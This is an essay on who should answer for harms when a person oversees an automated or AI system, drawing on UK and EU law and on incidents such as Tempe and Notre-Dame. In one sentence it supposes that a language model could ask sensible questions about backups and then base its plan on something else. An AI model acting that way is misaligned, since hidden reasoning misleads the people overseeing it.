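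Chiodo and colleagues claim that more exchange between person and machine makes a process easier to explain but responsibility harder to assign. Each question reveals something about what the machine is doing, so one large unexplained calculation becomes several smaller ones. If the program includes a question about backups, the technician learns that backups matter to its rating. She might also notice that it never includes one about patients.

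Responsibility becomes harder to assign when a program questions a person, because each answer affects the next question and each question affects how the person sees the case. Suppose a technician answers ten yes-or-no questions before a program isolates the wrong server. Engineers can change her fourth answer and rerun the program to find out whether that answer mattered. But the program may then ask a fifth question that she never saw, so they would have to guess her reply.

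Chiodo and colleagues call this trade-off unavoidable, but they support the claim with a verbal argument that depends on several assumptions, not with a proof. They use mathematics to define the setups, but they don't measure explanation or responsibility.

People can reasonably infer how a program works from its questions when those questions come from the calculation itself. A language model, however, could ask sensible questions about backups and then base its plan on something else.

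Another assumption is that the exchange has no fixed length. If the program always asks the same ten yes-or-no questions, there are only 2¹⁰, or 1,024, possible sets of answers, and engineers can run them all to see which answers would have changed the result. Twenty questions would produce about a million sets, which a computer may still be able to run. Chiodo and colleagues deliberately leave such intermediate setups out of their analysis, but an institution can choose one, and would get much of the explanation while still being able to trace the effect of each answer.

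They also treat responsibility as clearer when the person acts only at the end, but only the person's effect on the outcome is clearer. They classify the Tempe case as trivial monitoring and object to how the law assigned responsibility there, even though everyone could see what the operator did and failed to do. So a simple setup can make it easy to find someone to hold responsible without ensuring that it is the right person.

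Finally, the model treats a stop as producing no output, so being able to stop the program doesn't count as being able to change the result. That suits a calculation on paper, but stopping a program in the real world can have consequences. In a hospital, stopping it from isolating a system may let ransomware spread, and in a car, braking may save a life. If the technician has enough time and information, a decision to stop the program is as much hers as any other.

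### What three legal regimes require

Legislators have dealt with this problem by moving responsibility away from the person in the seat, by naming managers in advance, or by requiring organisations to give overseers what they need.

Under the UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, the person in the driving seat, called the user-in-charge, generally can't be prosecuted for how an authorised car drives while it is driving itself. The company behind the self-driving system must ensure that the car drives safely and legally, and the government can penalise the company if it does not. The company must also nominate an individual who can be prosecuted if the company gives false safety information. Under a separate Act from 2018, the car's insurer pays the victims first and can then try to recover the money from whoever was at fault.

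If the car issues a transition demand, the immunity lasts until the end of a set transition period. After that, the person has a driver's legal duties again, even if they haven't touched the wheel. The Act requires the period to be long enough for them to prepare, and the car has to deal safely with a person who doesn't respond. This makes it very clear who is responsible, because a court can read the moment of transfer from the car's recorder. But because the transfer happens when the period ends, whether or not the person is ready, a driver who has just looked up from a film may be responsible for driving in traffic they don't yet understand.

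The immunity covers only vehicles that the government has authorised as self-driving. It would not have protected an operator like the one in Tempe, who was testing a system that still needed her supervision. As of 2025, the government planned to bring the whole Act into force in the second half of 2027.

Under UK financial regulation, specific people are responsible before anything goes wrong. The Senior Managers and Certification Regime requires each senior manager to have a written statement of their responsibilities. If the firm breaks a rule in that area, regulators can penalise the manager, but they must show that he or she failed to take reasonable steps to prevent it. Below that level, a firm must certify at least once a year that certain staff are fit for their jobs. These staff include people who approve trading algorithms or changes to them, and people who monitor whether the algorithms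 comply with the rules.

A manager who depends on another company's work can still have to answer for how he supervised it, as happened at TSB, a British bank. In 2018 TSB used a supplier to move its customers' accounts to a new computer system, and many customers then could not use their accounts. In 2023 the Prudential Regulation Authority fined the bank's former chief information officer £81,620 because he had not done enough to check that the supplier was ready.

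The regime protects managers who took reasonable steps, which is fair but makes cases slow and difficult to prove. In July 2025 the Treasury proposed taking the certification rules out of legislation so that regulators could replace them with lighter ones. An institution outside finance can copy the most useful part, the written statement, without a change in the law.

The EU's AI Act divides the duty of oversight between two organisations. Article 14 requires the provider of a high-risk system to design it so that people can oversee it effectively, which includes being able to stop it safely. Article 26 requires the organisation using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. For most remote biometric identification, two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

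The postponed starting date is December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and August 2028 for AI that forms part of regulated products, such as medical devices. Article 26 would have helped the technician, since an employer cannot plausibly give someone authority over a decision that is over before she can read the alert. But neither article sets a minimum time or requires a named senior manager, and the Act's fines fall on organisations.

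| | Who answers for the machine | What the person beside it answers for | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK Automated Vehicles Act | The authorised company | Driving after the transition period | Relies on a clock, not on understanding |
| UK managers regime | The firm and the responsible senior manager | The approval or monitoring that they were certified to do | Covers only financial firms |
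| EU AI Act | The provider for the design and the user organisation for its use | The Act sets no personal penalty | No named manager and no minimum time |

### A rule for assigning ownership

A workable rule combines the strengths of these regimes. Each person answers for the choices they had the time, information and power to make, and a named owner answers for the design and for any choice nobody else was in a position to make.

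In ITPro's *Does Your AI Need a Psychologist?*, Donna Wilczek of Basware says that "accountability follows ownership of the process, not proximity to the mistake". In her view, an executive who approves an AI agent's role answers for that design, while an employee who reviews one exception answers only for the decision they can really make. Basware sells invoice-processing software, so she is not a neutral observer, but her view places more responsibility on her customers' executives than on their clerks.

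The hospital can apply the rule by filling in a table before the program starts, using response times from drills. The table for the pharmacy computer might look like this.

| Person | Choice | Time | Information | Power | Answers for it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manager, the named owner | To let the program isolate pharmacy computers | Weeks | Could have asked which jobs change files quickly | Could refuse | Yes |
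| Technician | Not to object | 4 s, when she needs 40 | Only the program's rating | Could block it | No |
| Supplier | To sell a detector that reacts to fast file changes | Months | Had test results | Could change it or warn customers | Yes |
| Engineer | To run the stocktake that night | Days | Nobody had told him about the program | Could move it | No |

The technician needed a window longer than four seconds and the engineer needed to know about the program, so the manager also has to explain why they lacked these things. This gives her a good reason to fix both problems beforehand. Under a rule that blamed the technician, she could protect herself by adding a useless veto.

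"Information" has to include what a person could reasonably have found out. Otherwise, the manager could avoid responsibility by not asking about stocktakes, and a technician could avoid it by leaving alerts unopened. If the technician was on duty and had 100 seconds, she would answer for ignoring the alert.

Two failures that Chiodo and colleagues describe show that the rule does not simply excuse whoever is lowest in the organisation. When Notre-Dame cathedral in Paris caught fire in April 2019, the alarm system sent a message that did not specify where the fire was. The employee who received it was on his third day in the job and working unsupervised. He had to send a guard to look before calling the fire brigade, and the guard climbed to the attic of the wrong building. Nobody called the brigade for over 30 minutes. The employee had some time, but he lacked information and had little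 power to act on the alarm alone. Whoever designed the procedure should answer for most of that delay.

In April 2025, an AI security scanner at the Melbourne Cricket Ground flagged two men for further checks. Staff did not check them with a metal detector, and both got in with guns. The staff had a clear warning, a suitable tool and apparently the power to stop the men, so they should answer for skipping the check. The scanner may also have raised so many false alarms that staff stopped taking the alarms seriously. The person in charge of the screening process should answer for that, and for whether staff had enough time to check each visitor.

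In Tempe, the rule would have made the operator answer for using her phone, but not for the lapses of attention that affect anyone who watches a machine for hours. A named owner at Uber would have had to explain the disabled brakes, the missing second operator and the lack of an effective check on whether operators were watching the road.

### Whether shared ownership lets everyone escape

The main objection to a rule that holds several parties responsible is that each can avoid answering for the outcome. The patient got the antibiotic five hours late, but the manager can admit only to a small mistake in the limits, the supplier only to a small weakness in the detector, and the technician to nothing. Blaming one person, even slightly unfairly, might at least make somebody careful.

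Each person answers in full for a different choice, so the objection isn't decisive, as it would be if the rule divided one responsibility among them. The manager must still explain the limits even though the supplier's detector was poor. Blaming the technician wouldn't make the system safer, because she can't do 40 seconds of work in four seconds, however careful she is.

Compensation needs a separate rule, because an injured patient shouldn't have to work out which choice caused the harm. Chiodo and colleagues suggest borrowing from British cases about mesothelioma, a cancer caused by asbestos. Some workers had breathed asbestos at several companies, and doctors could not tell which company's fibres had caused the disease. Courts held an employer liable if it had materially increased the worker's risk. At one stage, an employer responsible for 30% of a worker's exposure paid 30% of the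 damages. Parliament then changed the law in 2006 so that a worker could recover the full damages from one employer, who could claim shares from the others.

Divided and joint liability lead to different results when one party can't pay. Suppose a patient loses £100,000, and a court assigns 50% of the responsibility to the hospital, 40% to the supplier and 10% to a maintenance firm. If the supplier is bankrupt, the patient gets £60,000 under divided liability and £100,000 under joint liability. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, applies joint liability to companies that are liable for the same damage and treats software as a product.

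Joint liability also has drawbacks. A well-insured hospital may pay for a careless supplier's mistakes, and critics of the mesothelioma cases objected that the judges had relied more on public policy than on legal principle. Joint liability also ensures only that someone pays. Uber's settlement shows that a company can compensate a family without explaining its decisions to a public forum, so the duty to explain has to remain separate from liability.

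The objection applies more strongly to the named owner. An institution could appoint a junior manager who has no budget and can't switch the program off, and blame her whenever something fails. She would be a moral crumple zone one level higher. To prevent this, the owner must have the power to redesign the program and to suspend it, as Daria Hvizdalova of the software company Make also argues in the ITPro article. A board can check this by asking for the last change the owner made against someone's wishes. If she has never made one, she may not have needed to, or the person who appointed her may hold the real authority.

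Ownership can also lapse when people change jobs. If the manager leaves in May, her successor may not know about the four-second window when the program isolates the pharmacy computer in June. The hospital could give the successor 30 days to review the limits, make a more senior manager the owner in the meantime, and suspend any limit that nobody has accepted by the deadline. The former manager would still have to explain why she chose four seconds, so the hospital should keep her written reasons and make sure the board can call her.

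Some accidents will still be nobody's fault. The manager may have tested the program on every job she could find, given the technician two minutes and still met a failure that no one had foreseen. She should explain the failure to the board but not be punished for it. The hospital should compensate the patient anyway, because it accepted the program's risks in return for its speed.
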